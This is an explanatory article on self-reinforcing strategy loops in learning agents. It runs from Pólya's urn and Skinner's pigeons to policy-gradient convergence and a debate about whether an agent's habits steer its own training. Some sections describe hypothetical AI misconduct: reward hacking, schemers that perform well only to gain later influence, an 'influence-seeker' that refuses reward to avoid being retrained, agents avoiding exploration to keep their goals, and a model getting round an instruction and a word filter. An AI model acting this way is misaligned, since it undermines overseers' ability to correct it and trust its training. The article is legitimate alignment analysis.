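# Self-reinforcing strategy loops in learning agents

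## What it means for behaviour to be reinforced because it was reinforced before

In a self-reinforcing strategy loop, a learning agent repeats a strategy because it brought reward in the past, and the repetition itself brings the strategy more reward, with nothing outside the agent confirming that it works. The agent may be an animal, a person or a computer program, but much of the current interest concerns artificial neural networks that learn by trial and error, including large language models. Psychologists call the subject superstitious behaviour, economists call it lock-in, and probabilists call it the rich getting richer. Machine-learning researchers discuss it under headings such as exploration, self-training and reward hacking.

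### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. It chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation and is usually a neural network. The actions are moves for a chess program and fragments of text for a language model, which writes a full solution to a maths problem as a long chain of fragments. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. Because each action is sampled, ten rollouts on the same problem can all differ.

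Some process then gives the rollout a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable. *Reinforcement* is an update that makes an action more probable because reward followed it. The algorithm has a record that the reward came after the action, but no separate information about whether the action caused it. In the simplest algorithms, if a successful rollout contains one good step and nine pointless ones, all ten are reinforced.

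The number is also rarely what the designers want. They want a clean office or a correct proof, but they measure a stand-in for it. This stand-in, which training raises, is called the *proxy reward*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional cleaning robot. If its reward depends on an environment free of messes, the robot might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it can't see through. The proxy can then go up while the office stays dirty, which is roughly what people mean by reward hacking.

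### The loop, and a test for it

Suppose a policy can approach a kind of problem in two ways, A and B, and starts out choosing each half the time. It happens to choose A and receives a reward. The update makes A more probable, so A appears in more of the later rollouts and is reinforced more often. A never did better than B. It received more reinforcement because earlier reinforcement had made it more frequent.

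*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes a simple rule from the psychology of learning in which each successful choice of A moves the probability of A a fixed fraction of the remaining way towards 1. If the fraction is one tenth, three successful choices of A in a row raise its probability from 50 percent to 55, then 59.5, then about 63.6. A successful choice of B lowers the probability of A by a tenth of its current value.

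When every choice succeeds, the probability of choosing A doesn't change on average, whatever its current value. At 80 percent, for example, it rises two points with probability 0.8 and falls eight with probability 0.2. It still can't stay at 80 percent, because every update moves it by one of those amounts. It can settle only at 0 or 1, so the learner ends up always doing A or always doing B, with an even chance of each, although the two options are rewarded equally.

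In ordinary learning, a strategy works, earns reward and becomes frequent, which looks much the same from outside as a self-reinforcing loop. The difference is whether the next update would change if the strategy's real effect changed. If a chess program's favourite opening starts to lose games, the reward falls and the next update makes that opening less probable. This is ordinary learning, however ingrained the opening has become. In a self-reinforcing loop, the update would be the same whether the strategy worked or did nothing, so only the strategy's own history keeps it in place.

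*Entrenchment* occurs when a strategy persists although a better one exists and would earn reward if the agent tried it. A policy that chooses A 99 percent of the time may respond promptly when A stops earning reward. But if B became twice as good as A, the next hundred updates would barely reflect the change, because the policy tries B only about once in a hundred attempts.

### Pólya's urn

Probability theory has a pure case of the loop. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another ball of the same colour, and this repeats forever. Each colour stands for a strategy, each draw for an attempt, and each added ball for a reinforcement. The rule for adding balls depends only on the draw, so neither colour has any merit that could affect the result.

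The share of red balls settles down as the urn fills. Where it settles is the odd part, and Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, gives a short derivation. Take any particular order of $n$ draws in which red comes up $k$ times. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive draws gives

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

whatever the order, because the total number of balls always runs 2, 3, 4 and so on, while the red and blue counts each climb one at a time. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such orders. The product of the two expressions is $1/(n+1)$, so every count of red draws from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. In the limit, the red share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An urn that ends up between 90 and 100 percent red is just as likely as one that ends up between 45 and 55 percent.

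Chance in the first few draws largely determines the outcome. If seven of the first eight draws are red, there are then eight red balls and two blue, and the probability that the eventual red share exceeds one half is about 98 percent. Such lopsided starts are common. On average, in four runs out of nine, at least seven of the first eight draws are the same colour.

Mailler also notes that the urn behaves exactly like a procedure that picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, once, and then tosses a coin with that bias to choose each new ball. Someone trying to detect such a loop from a single run, however long, therefore can't tell whether red's steady 80 percent comes from accumulated luck or from a propensity fixed at 80 percent from the start. To answer the counterfactual question, someone has to change what the strategy does or know how the reward came about.

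A small change to the rule makes the outcome depend on how well each option works. Pemantle considers a medical trial in which doctors draw from the urn to choose between two treatments, with success probabilities $p$ and $q$, and add a ball of the drawn colour only if the treatment succeeds. If the probabilities are equal, the limiting proportion is random again. If $p$ is larger, the proportion of patients given the better treatment tends to one, but this can be slow. The chance of assigning the worse treatment to patient $n$ shrinks on the order of $n^{-(p-q)/p}$. With success rates of 60 and 50 percent, this is $n^{-1/6}$, so a millionfold increase in patients cuts the chance by a factor of only ten.

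Real feedback isn't a complete safeguard either. Pemantle reports a result by Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès on a similar scheme, where each success moves a fraction of the rival option's share to the option just tried. If those fractions shrink more slowly than $1/n$, the worse option has a positive probability of winning. A run of early successes for the worse option drives the better option's share so low that it gets only finitely many further trials. For fractions of the form $C/(n+C)$, the worse option has no chance of winning if and only if $C$ is below $1/p$.

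If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the red share converges to one half in every run, so there is no permanent lock-in. But the pull towards one half is so weak that the urn must grow about $2^{500}$ times larger to halve an imbalance. The limit is therefore little help in predicting the outcome of a training run of any practical length.

### Skinner's pigeons

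Urns are also used to model real learners. The law of effect, a hypothesis more than a century old, holds that a subject makes each choice with a probability proportional to the total reward that choice has brought so far. Pemantle points out that such a learner behaves like an urn, although these models have had mixed results in experiments on animals and people.

*'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, a 1948 paper by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes the best-known experiment on the loop itself. A clock swung a food hopper within reach of hungry pigeons at regular intervals, "with no reference whatsoever to the bird's behavior". The hopper typically came every 15 seconds and stayed for five. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly in counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an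 upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

Skinner's explanation describes such a loop. The bird happens to be doing something when the food arrives, so it tends to do it again. If the next feeding comes soon enough, the bird is likely to be doing the same thing, which strengthens the behaviour further. On this account, intervals of 15 seconds worked well and intervals of a minute much less well because a longer wait leaves more time for unrewarded repetitions. An established ritual could survive longer gaps, though. One bird acquired a side-to-side hop, and after Skinner stopped the food, he recorded more than 10,000 hops before the habit died away. He later restored the hop with timed feeding. When he extinguished it again and resumed the timed feeding, the bird began walking about the cage instead.

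Food would have come just as often, he observed, if the pigeon had done nothing. So the counterfactual question gets a mostly negative answer. Food follows the hop whether the hop summons it or does nothing at all, and the credit is the same in both cases. (A hop that drove the food away would be different, and a bird could in principle learn that.)

It is much less clear whether this happened in the pigeons. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure while an observer recorded each bird's behaviour. Food came every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and two of the four birds were kept on timed food for more than 130 sessions. Two kinds of behaviour emerged. *Interim activities*, such as turning or flapping, occurred after a feeding and rarely coincided with food. The *terminal response* began later in the interval and usually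 continued until the food came. In all four birds, it eventually became pecking at or near the food-hopper wall.

Skinner's account does not easily explain how pecking began. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food followed this act more often than any other. By his account, the act should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session, so pecking replaced its most rewarded act without ever having been rewarded itself.

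Staddon and Simmelhag propose an account modelled on natural selection. Principles of variation produce behaviours suited to the situation before any reinforcement has happened, and reinforcement then selects some of these behaviours by eliminating the others. Pecking is among the initial behaviours because food makes pigeons peck, and the passage of time comes to stand in for the food. They concede that this process, called stimulus substitution, doesn't explain every case. For example, one of their birds kept its head in the food opening until the schedule changed.

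Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested the loop directly. If accidental reinforcement builds rituals, an established habit should continue to be reinforced. They trained two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave all four food every 15 seconds regardless of behaviour. The trained habits declined rapidly, and all four birds drifted into much the same routine of stepping, head-bobbing and bumping along the hopper wall. In another experiment, they cancelled the food whenever a bird stayed near the hopper. The routine still appeared in all four birds, then faded in three.

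One critique of Skinner's work with pigeons concludes that his explanation is wrong and that regular feeding draws out food-seeking patterns that pigeons already have. It found almost none of the pecking that Staddon and Simmelhag reported, except with a different strain of bird or much longer training, so Skinner's critics don't fully agree with each other. In *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner wrote that he was "quite sure of my original observation" and had repeated it many times, but the dispute is mostly about why the rituals appear.

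The critics have the better evidence on that question, although the head-start experiment used only four birds and three days of training. However, other researchers had found that pigeons trained to peck a lighted key go on pecking after the food stops depending on it. Timberlake and Lucas attributed this to key-pecking being close to natural feeding. The pigeons are therefore poor evidence that chance credit can build a habit from nothing, but decent evidence that a learner's existing tendencies can outweigh its reward history. Pólya's urn leaves out such tendencies because it starts with one ball of each colour.

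### Three places for a loop to form

Loops in learning agents differ in where the reward comes from and where the habit is stored. In a *sampling loop*, the reward comes from outside, but the agent's habits determine which actions it tries, and so which actions reward can reinforce. For example, someone finds a decent restaurant on their first night in a new town and goes back every week. The food is good, and a few bad meals would send them elsewhere, but they never eat at the better place two streets away. The scheme that Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès studied goes wrong in the same way.

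A *self-reward loop* computes the reward from the agent's own outputs or judgements. It is like a pupil marking their own spelling test from memory. They write "seperate", see that it matches the spelling they remember, mark it correct and feel surer of it next time. A language model can do something similar with majority-vote reward, which rewards a rollout when its final answer matches the most common answer among the model's own rollouts.

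In a *memory loop*, the agent repeats a strategy because it reads a stored record of the strategy's past success, while its network stays unchanged. Suppose a cook writes "rest the dough overnight, works well" on a recipe card, follows the card every time and adds a tick after each good loaf. The ticks accumulate even if the bread would be just as good after an hour's rest, and a friend who is given the card and follows it picks up the same habit.

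*External validation* is evidence of success from a process that the agent doesn't control and whose verdict doesn't come from the agent. A dictionary provides it for the spelling test, because the pupil can't alter the dictionary and didn't supply its spellings. The cleaning robot's camera doesn't provide it, because the robot can switch the camera off. A teacher who gives full marks because the pupil reports having checked the work doesn't provide it either, because the verdict comes from the pupil even though the teacher is a separate person.

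A signal is evidence that a strategy works only if it would be different when the strategy fails. Skinner's clock didn't depend on the pigeon's actions or judgement, but the food was not evidence that the pigeon's behaviour worked, because it would have come anyway. Even a signal that meets this condition covers only what the agent has tried. Someone who eats well at one restaurant for a year learns a lot about that restaurant but nothing about the one two streets away.

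## The view that an agent's own behaviour steers its training

A reward function scores what an agent does, which depends largely on the agent's existing habits. Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, conclude that the designers and the agent both select which behaviours training reinforces. The designers choose what to reward, but the agent limits what can be rewarded by producing some behaviours and never producing others, and its influence may be the stronger of the two.

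Much of the case for this view appears in the comments under Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an online post that defends nearly the opposite. A *wrapper-mind* is an agent that makes every decision to serve one fixed goal. Ruthenis considers any process that improves an agent through small corrections, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, and calls the quantity the process selects for R. Ruthenis argues that if the agent has to do well in very many situations, some of them new, any set of habits will fail in at least one, and only an agent that represents and pursues R will do well in all of them. Any other goal will sooner or later reduce the R it gets, and training will remove that goal. The process therefore moves towards agents that already act the way the next correction would make them act.

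Ruthenis's main critic in the comments replied that an agent can escape correction without pursuing R. If it stops exploring, or systematically avoids the situations that bring reward, it also receives very small updates. An agent with some other goal could also do everything R requires for as long as that served its purposes. It would then receive the same updates as one that sincerely pursued R.

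### No update without an attempt

However large a reward is, it has no effect on the update if no rollout collects it. Rewarding the agent's usual choice also makes the alternatives less probable, even though the agent has learned nothing about them.

The same limit applies to large neural networks. The training algorithm adjusts the network by tracing back through the computation that produced the agent's actions. The critic points out that if this computation contains a branch, the algorithm traces back only through the branch the network took. Many algorithms also compare each reward with what the agent usually gets, so a habit that brings the usual reward is neither strengthened nor weakened. A habit can therefore last either because repetition strengthens it or because it gives the algorithm nothing to correct.

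The critic thinks this undermines the idea that a reward function implies a particular goal. The updates depend on both the reward function and the agent's behaviour during training, so the reward function alone doesn't determine what training will produce. The critic compares this with teaching a dog to sit. The trainer has to reward something related to sitting, but the training works mostly because the dog already sits from time to time and likes treats enough to try different things. The same treats on the same schedule would presumably teach a tortoise very little.

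Ruthenis asks why training would give an agent sophisticated abilities unless they served R. The critic answers that updates can improve an ability only in ways that the agent's own attempts reveal, and that general abilities are useful for almost any goal. People use much the same problem-solving skills in a classroom as at work. An agent that gets better at planning for its own purposes will also score better on R, and the reward will strengthen the planning without changing the purposes.

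Another commenter under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* makes a related point with a simpler agent. A network could learn to move right whenever it detects a circle. If that habit happens to earn reward, the updates will strengthen it, but the network will still be making decisions about round things. The commenter objects to describing such a network as aimed at the reward with some error, since it never represents the reward.

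### A boat, a chess program and a database

Ruthenis asked for a short concrete example of an agent developing in a direction that its reward doesn't favour, and the critic gave three.

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, well known in alignment writing for a program that learned to circle in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. In the critic's telling, the boat happens to loop in the lagoon early in training and scores points, which reinforce looping. A boat that keeps looping rarely reaches the finish, so finishing is rarely reinforced, and training gradually selects against it.

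The real game is weaker evidence for the critic than this suggests, because its designers mistakenly rewarded hitting certain objects instead of winning the race. Circling through a patch of those objects in the lagoon therefore earned points. If the objects vanished, the points would stop and the updates would discourage looping, as in ordinary learning. The boat's habits may also have kept it from discovering how many points a full race would have earned, but the points in the lagoon are enough to explain the looping.

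Much of the later discussion therefore concerns an altered CoastRunners that rewards only winning. The critic imagines a part of the network that steers left whenever the boat is in the lagoon. Steering left takes the boat in a circle, so it stays in the lagoon and the same part activates again. Ruthenis objected that this loop does not change the network, since the update comes only when the race ends. The critic agreed that the behaviour can sustain itself without any update, but argued that it still determines what the agent experiences, and so what later updates are based on. If the boat never leaves the lagoon, it never wins or receives a reward, so nothing overwrites the steering habit.

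A boat that makes one loop and then wins is a different case, because the reward reinforces the whole rollout, including the loop, much as Skinner's timed food was supposed to reinforce whatever the pigeon was doing. Ruthenis answers that shorter loops win sooner, so training should shrink the loop until it disappears. The critic accepts this in theory but doubts that real training lasts long enough. The altered game supports the critic's view best when the habit blocks the reward completely.

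The critic's chess example uses MuZero, a program that learns board games by playing them and plans its moves by looking ahead with a model it has learned. The critic imagines taking a version that already plays chess well and training it on a new reward, which is 1 whenever the program sends its king out unprotected into the path of enemy pawns and 0 otherwise. A good chess player protects its king and keeps it away from the centre, so the program avoids the rewarded position and the positions that could lead to it. Every rollout therefore scores 0. The program's estimates of how good each position is can't reflect the new reward either, because they are learned from the positions it reaches.

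Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If each of five necessary blunders has a one in a thousand chance, the full sequence occurs once in $10^{15}$ attempts. The critic concedes that even an unbiased search would have trouble finding a narrow set of games among the many possible in chess. The fair comparison is with an untrained program. If it occasionally reached the rewarded position, as a player moving at random might, then the trained program's skill would be the obstacle.

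The chess program's careful play is entrenched, although nothing currently reinforces it. Reinforcement during the earlier training created the habit, and the new training cannot remove it because there are no successful rollouts to learn from.

The critic's last example is an imaginary language model called GPT-7, which trains using a database it can read and write. For each piece of training text, the model retrieves relevant material, adds notes, and stores its output in the database. Because of an accident in the order of the training data, it develops an early tendency to retrieve the Navy Seal copypasta, a boastful joke text that internet users often paste into discussions. Its notes start to resemble the joke, and the model can retrieve them later because they are stored in the database. After enough rounds, it ignores the text it should be annotating.

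This is close to Pólya's urn. Each time the model draws the joke, it puts back another copy, and the story includes no check on whether the joke was useful. The loop runs partly through stored text and partly through changes to the network. It only requires retrieval to favour text that is already common in the database, so the model needs no intelligence or liking for the joke. The critic also supposes that the model is clever enough to get round both an instruction not to use such texts and a filter for the word "Navy". That adds a motive the loop doesn't need. The urn-like part of the example is much more convincing than the part about evasion.

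An agent that understood how training works could also deliberately avoid exploring to keep its present goals. None of the three examples depends on this, and ordinary habits are enough to explain the first two.

### Updates from the agent's own estimates

In all of this, the outside reward does the reinforcing and the agent merely controls what reaches it. The critic argues that the agent can also contribute to the reinforcement itself. Many training methods give the agent a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead. After each action, they compute an error

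$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimate before the action, $V(s')$ is the estimate after it, $r$ is any reward that arrived in between and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error strengthens the action. Suppose the estimate is 5 before a turn and 8 after it, the discount is 1 and no reward has arrived. The error is 3, so the turn becomes more probable although the game has paid nothing for it.

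The critic expects any competitive method for training general-purpose agents to work like this, because learning a complex task would be hopelessly slow if updates came only with rewards. Ruthenis had assumed simpler training and took the point seriously. But the formula also limits how far an agent can steer its own training. If the boat circles back to where it started and collects nothing, its estimate returns to its starting value. Every rise along the way is matched by a fall, so with a discount of 1 the errors add up to zero. The estimates can credit the wrong actions for a while, but they can't keep crediting an unrewarded circle indefinitely. Wrong estimates are more dangerous when they concern places the agent never visits. If it wrongly estimates that the open sea is worthless, only going there will correct the estimate.

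The critic suggests another route for agents with some form of memory. Suppose the boat comes to prefer elegant loops, although the game rewards only winning. It could practise loops during a race, improve as it went and then sail to the finish. If training gives more credit to actions close to the reward, the later, better loops will get more credit than the early, clumsy ones. Some networks do improve within a single attempt, without any change to their weights. Ruthenis replies that the boat would first have to learn to practise, and that reward would build this ability only for racing. The critic admits that the real boat was far too simple to do this, or even to prefer elegant loops. The example shows that an unrewarded skill could improve under an outside reward, but it gives little reason to expect this early in training.

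### Selection among patterns of thought

The boat's habits are patterns of movement. A language model that reasons in text before it acts also has habits of reasoning, and training can select among these too. Suppose a model is rewarded when the programs it writes pass a set of tests. In some rollouts it reasons about what the user needs, and in others about what the tests will check. If reasoning about the tests leads to more passes, the updates strengthen both the successful code and the reasoning that led to it. The model then reasons about tests more often, perhaps even in situations unrelated to programming.

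The behavioural selection model generalises this idea. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises the model as a causal chain. A motivation influences actions, the actions bring reward, the reward determines how strongly training reinforces them, and the reinforcement determines how much influence the motivation will have over the AI's behaviour in deployment. A motivation is *fit* to the extent that the actions it causes lead to this influence. Because training affects motivations only through the actions they cause, quite different motivations can be equally fit if they lead to the same actions.

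In this model, at least three families of motivation could be as fit as possible. *Fitness-seekers* want the influence itself, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. *Schemers* perform well in training because influence would later let them do something else they want. The third family consists of patchworks of narrower drives, such as a liking for tidy code and a dislike of error messages, that together happen to produce the behaviour that training favours.

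Fitness-seekers, schemers and agents with a patchwork of motivations would all behave in roughly the same way during training, so their rewards can't determine which of them emerges. Redwood Research suggests that a single goal might have an advantage over a patchwork because it applies everywhere and so is reinforced in more situations. Schemers share this advantage, but they need an extra step of reasoning to check that seeking fitness still serves their later goal. During training the answer is always yes, so the step never changes their behaviour and might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This account is plausible, but the essay presents it as an argument, not a finding.

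### How being reinforced could become an aim

Redwood Research distinguishes fitness-seekers by which link in the chain they pursue. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* aims for a high reward on the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. For a language model solving a maths problem, the episode would normally be the whole solution.

A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the credit that goes to its present action. In basic reinforcement learning, an update strengthens the action at step $t$ in proportion to its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

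$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If three successive actions bring rewards of 0, 0 and 10 and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, their returns are 8.1, 9 and 10. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action's return equals that reward, so a model that seeks return behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode. If every training episode is like this, the training gives no reason to expect one kind of model over the other.

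Reward and return can differ when training treats the actions in an episode differently. For example, a supervisor might mark each step of a long task separately, with the credit for a step depending only on its own mark. An agent can then earn more credit for a step by making it look impressive and leaving the difficulties to the next one. An agent that cared about the episode as a whole would receive less reinforcement than one that maximised the credit for each step separately. Return comes after reward in the chain that leads to an update, so the updates follow return where the two differ.

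Redwood Research defines an *influence-seeker* as a pattern of thought that seeks influence over the AI's behaviour as an end in itself, and that would give up reward now if this helped it persist. Suppose developers openly offer an AI the highest possible reward for a harmful act, and the AI believes both the offer and their warning that they will retrain it afterwards. A pure reward-seeker would accept, but an influence-seeker would decline because the retraining would remove it.

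Ordinary details of a training algorithm could favour patterns of thought that aim at being reinforced. Many algorithms limit how far one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20 percent, so beyond some point a higher return brings no further reinforcement. Suppose, to simplify, that any return above 10 counts as 10. One action reliably returns 10. Another returns 200 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, so its average is 20. A pattern that maximises average return will choose the gamble. But the reliable action receives full reinforcement every time and the gamble only a tenth of the time, so a pattern that aims at being reinforced will choose the reliable action and gain influence faster. Redwood Research notes that the same pressure could instead produce a pattern that still aims at return but gives little extra weight to very large returns.

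Developers could also produce influence-seekers by accident. If they catch an AI seeking reward and train that behaviour away, they favour patterns of thought that involve looking further ahead, to what will get those patterns removed. A schemer could also become an influence-seeker if it lost track of its original purpose but kept trying to get selected. Redwood Research considers influence-seekers about as plausible as reward-seekers, partly because many different pressures could lead to them.

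An influence-seeker would be an unusual self-reinforcing loop because its aim would stay the same while its strategy changed. It would change strategy as soon as the old one stopped being reinforced, so its behaviour would respond to outside reward at least as quickly as any ordinary learner's. Testing it by altering the reward and observing its behaviour would therefore reveal no problem, even though each successful change of strategy would strengthen the aim further.

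All of this is conjecture about motivations that nobody has isolated in a real system. Redwood Research reports signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, but calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. One reason for doubt is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that some unwanted shortcut is acceptable. Taking the shortcut then doesn't require a bad motive, so a well-meaning model can earn nearly as much reinforcement as a fitness-seeker. Redwood also describes its categories as idealised, expects real systems to have mixed motives, and allows for barriers that keep an AI from ever exploring certain motivations. As with the chess program, training can't select a motivation that never influences a rollout.

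### A toy model of reward-seeking

How much a rare pattern's starting frequency matters depends on what else the agent is learning, and a toy mathematical model makes this precise. It sorts rollouts into those in which the AI reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. Let $p$ be the share of reward-seeking rollouts, $a$ their average reward and $b$ the average reward of the others. The overall average is

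$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Each of the three quantities follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, controlled by a single adjustable number. If training moves each number in the direction that raises $J$, the three numbers move at speeds proportional to

$$p(1-p)(a-b), \qquad p\,a(1-a), \qquad (1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

for $p$, $a$ and $b$ respectively. The factor $p$ in the first two expressions is the agent's own contribution to selection. Reward-seeking improves and spreads only as fast as the agent practises it.

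Suppose reward-seeking appears in $p = 1$ percent of rollouts and earns an average reward of $a = 0.6$, while the task-specific skill earns $b = 0.3$. The parameter that sets $b$ then changes 70 times as fast as the one that sets $p$, because 99 percent of the practice goes to the task-specific skill. Once $b$ catches up with $a$, reward-seeking has no advantage left and stops spreading. The task-specific skill therefore stays dominant because it started out more common. The agent loses no reward in this case, since by then the skill works just as well. To become dominant in a single environment, reward-seeking has to spread before the task-specific skill catches up, or improve quickly enough to stay ahead.

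Training in many environments helps reward-seeking compete with task-specific skills if reward-seeking carries over between environments and those skills don't. With complete carry-over, about 70 similar environments would cancel the 70-fold difference in starting speed. In the toy model, the *critical diversity* is the number of environments at which reward-seeking wins, and it rises as the starting frequency of reward-seeking falls. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments gave the same general pattern across varied starting conditions and amounts of carry-over.

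This partly supports Ruthenis, who expected varied training to favour agents aimed directly at what training rewards. It also supports the critic, because the amount of variety needed depends on what the agent already tends to do. But the simulations assume that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as other skills. Some other skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over widely. The model includes no penalty for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking takes, and it doesn't let reward-seeking draw on task-specific skills the agent has learned. An AI could also learn which actions bring reward in every training environment without ever thinking about reward, as the network in the circle example does.

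The toy model comes with a warning against taking its details seriously before anyone has tested them. The suggested test is to train small language models in which experimenters set the starting frequency, the advantage and the carry-over, and then see whether reward-seeking spreads as the equations predict.

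## The view that external reward wears such habits away

Ruthenis accepts that an agent's behaviour affects which updates it gets, but expects external reward to eventually outweigh this effect. On this view, a useless habit reinforced only because it happened to accompany success can't develop into anything more, and any training that produces general competence will also expose the agent to better options.

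### Why a useless habit shouldn't grow

Suppose a language model opens every maths solution with a short rhyme. A correct solution reinforces the rhyme along with the algebra, but the reward doesn't depend on the rhyme's quality, so training never makes the rhymes cleverer or more elaborate. If long rhymes leave less room for working, training shortens them, which makes the habit more compatible with success. Ruthenis expected the racing boat's loops to shrink in the same way.

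According to Ruthenis, practice within a single attempt doesn't change this much. Even if a model improves at both rhyming and algebra as it writes, the update at the end favours attempts in which the algebra improved unusually fast, however much the rhyming improved. Both skills therefore gain from practice within attempts, but only algebra also gains from selection between them.

An agent could in principle avoid this by working harder at the maths whenever it had just produced a rhyme it liked, so that good rhymes and reward coincided. Ruthenis thinks this would take very advanced abilities, because the agent would have to recognise that it is in training, judge its output by its own standards and understand what causes an update. Training on the external reward would have to produce those abilities first.

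The argument holds only if the habit makes solutions worse. If the rhyme takes up no useful space, solutions without it do no better, so the updates don't push the agent to drop it.

The other half of the reply concerns variety. In the comments under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Ruthenis imagines an environment so varied that a fixed set of habits covering it would not fit in the agent's memory. Training therefore has to build a general ability to work out new habits as the agent goes. Reward reinforces that ability together with whatever purpose it served. If proofs are rewarded and rhymes are not, using the ability to find a better proof strengthens both the ability and the tendency to use it on proofs, while using it to find a better rhyme strengthens neither. After many attempts, the agent has a powerful general ability that it uses only to pursue reward or something very close to it.

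Ruthenis adds that such an agent would have to explore widely. An agent that could think of something as strange as inventing technology would presumably also notice, more often than not, when a better strategy was available. Ruthenis also admits to having sometimes overlooked exploration, because in the more familiar case of self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict data it didn't choose.

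The critic mainly objects that this claim risks being true by definition. If someone describes an agent that kept a useless habit, Ruthenis can answer that the agent's training wasn't varied enough, so no example could count against the claim. The critic also doubts that enough variety is practical. It might take a trillion attempts, while the agent settles on some other aim in the first million. A capable agent also has to explore selectively, because most unfamiliar actions are useless or dangerous, like walking off a cliff.

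The critic's remaining doubt is whether real training lasts long enough to remove even a habit that lowers external reward. A small calculation gives some idea of how long that takes.

### How long a better action takes to catch up

Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.5 and action B gives a reward of 1.0, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy chooses B. A *softmax* policy assigns each action a score and chooses that action with probability proportional to $e$ raised to the score. B's score minus A's is therefore the log-odds of B, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

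Policy gradient, the standard way of training such a policy, moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward $J$ fastest. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the rate for each action $a$ as

$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-J\bigr)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability and $r(a)$ its reward. Here $J = 0.5 + 0.5p$. The score of B therefore rises at rate $0.5\,p(1-p)$ and the score of A falls at the same rate, so the log-odds of B grow at rate $p(1-p)$. From a starting probability $p_0$, the time until the policy chooses B half the time is

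$$\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

One unit of time is one update with a learning rate of 1, and smaller learning rates need proportionally more updates.

| Starting probability of B | Time to reach 50 percent | Updates at a learning rate of 0.4 | Batches of eight rollouts without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 13 | 33 | 43 percent |
| 1 percent | 108 | 270 | 92 percent |
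| 0.1 percent | 1,013 | 2,530 | 99 percent |

The time is roughly $1/p_0$, so a habit that is ten times stronger takes about ten times as long to wear away. The first two columns of times assume the exact gradient, which uses the true rewards of both actions whether or not the policy samples them. The delay therefore comes from the factor $p$ rather than from missing reward information or unlucky sampling. The same factor slowed the spread of reward-seeking in the toy model.

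The times in the table also depend on how much more reward B gives than A. If A gave a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.5, every time would be five times longer. If A and B gave the same reward, the log-odds wouldn't change, as in the example of the rhyme that doesn't reduce reward.

### Guaranteed convergence, possibly after a very long time

A theorem supports Ruthenis's view. With exact gradients, a softmax policy always ends up choosing the best action, whatever its starting habits. Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that the shortfall in average reward after $t$ updates is at most a constant divided by $c^2t$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. They also showed that $c$ is greater than zero.

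But $c$ can be tiny, as their own three-action example shows. The actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts out choosing the worst one 94 percent of the time. When the best action starts at 5 percent and the second best at 1 percent, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy drifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The loop reinforces itself even though the policy has perfect information and chance plays no part. At the start of the slow run, the second-best action's score rises more than four times as fast as the best action's because the policy is five times as likely to choose it.

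Tasks with many steps can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct tasks in which the number of updates is at least

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of situations the agent can be in and $\gamma$ is the discount. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, and $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". The number of situations is thus raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. If that power were only 8, a task with 100 situations would need $10^{16}$ updates at a learning rate of 1. This happens with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy.

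The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the intuition that progress stalls when the best action's probability is close to zero. Training can push it there in a task with two steps. Suppose A still gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 1.0 only if the agent follows it with the right second move, which it currently makes 30 percent of the time. B's average reward is then 0.3, so the update makes the agent choose B less often. The agent then gets less practice at the second move, which it needs to make B worthwhile.

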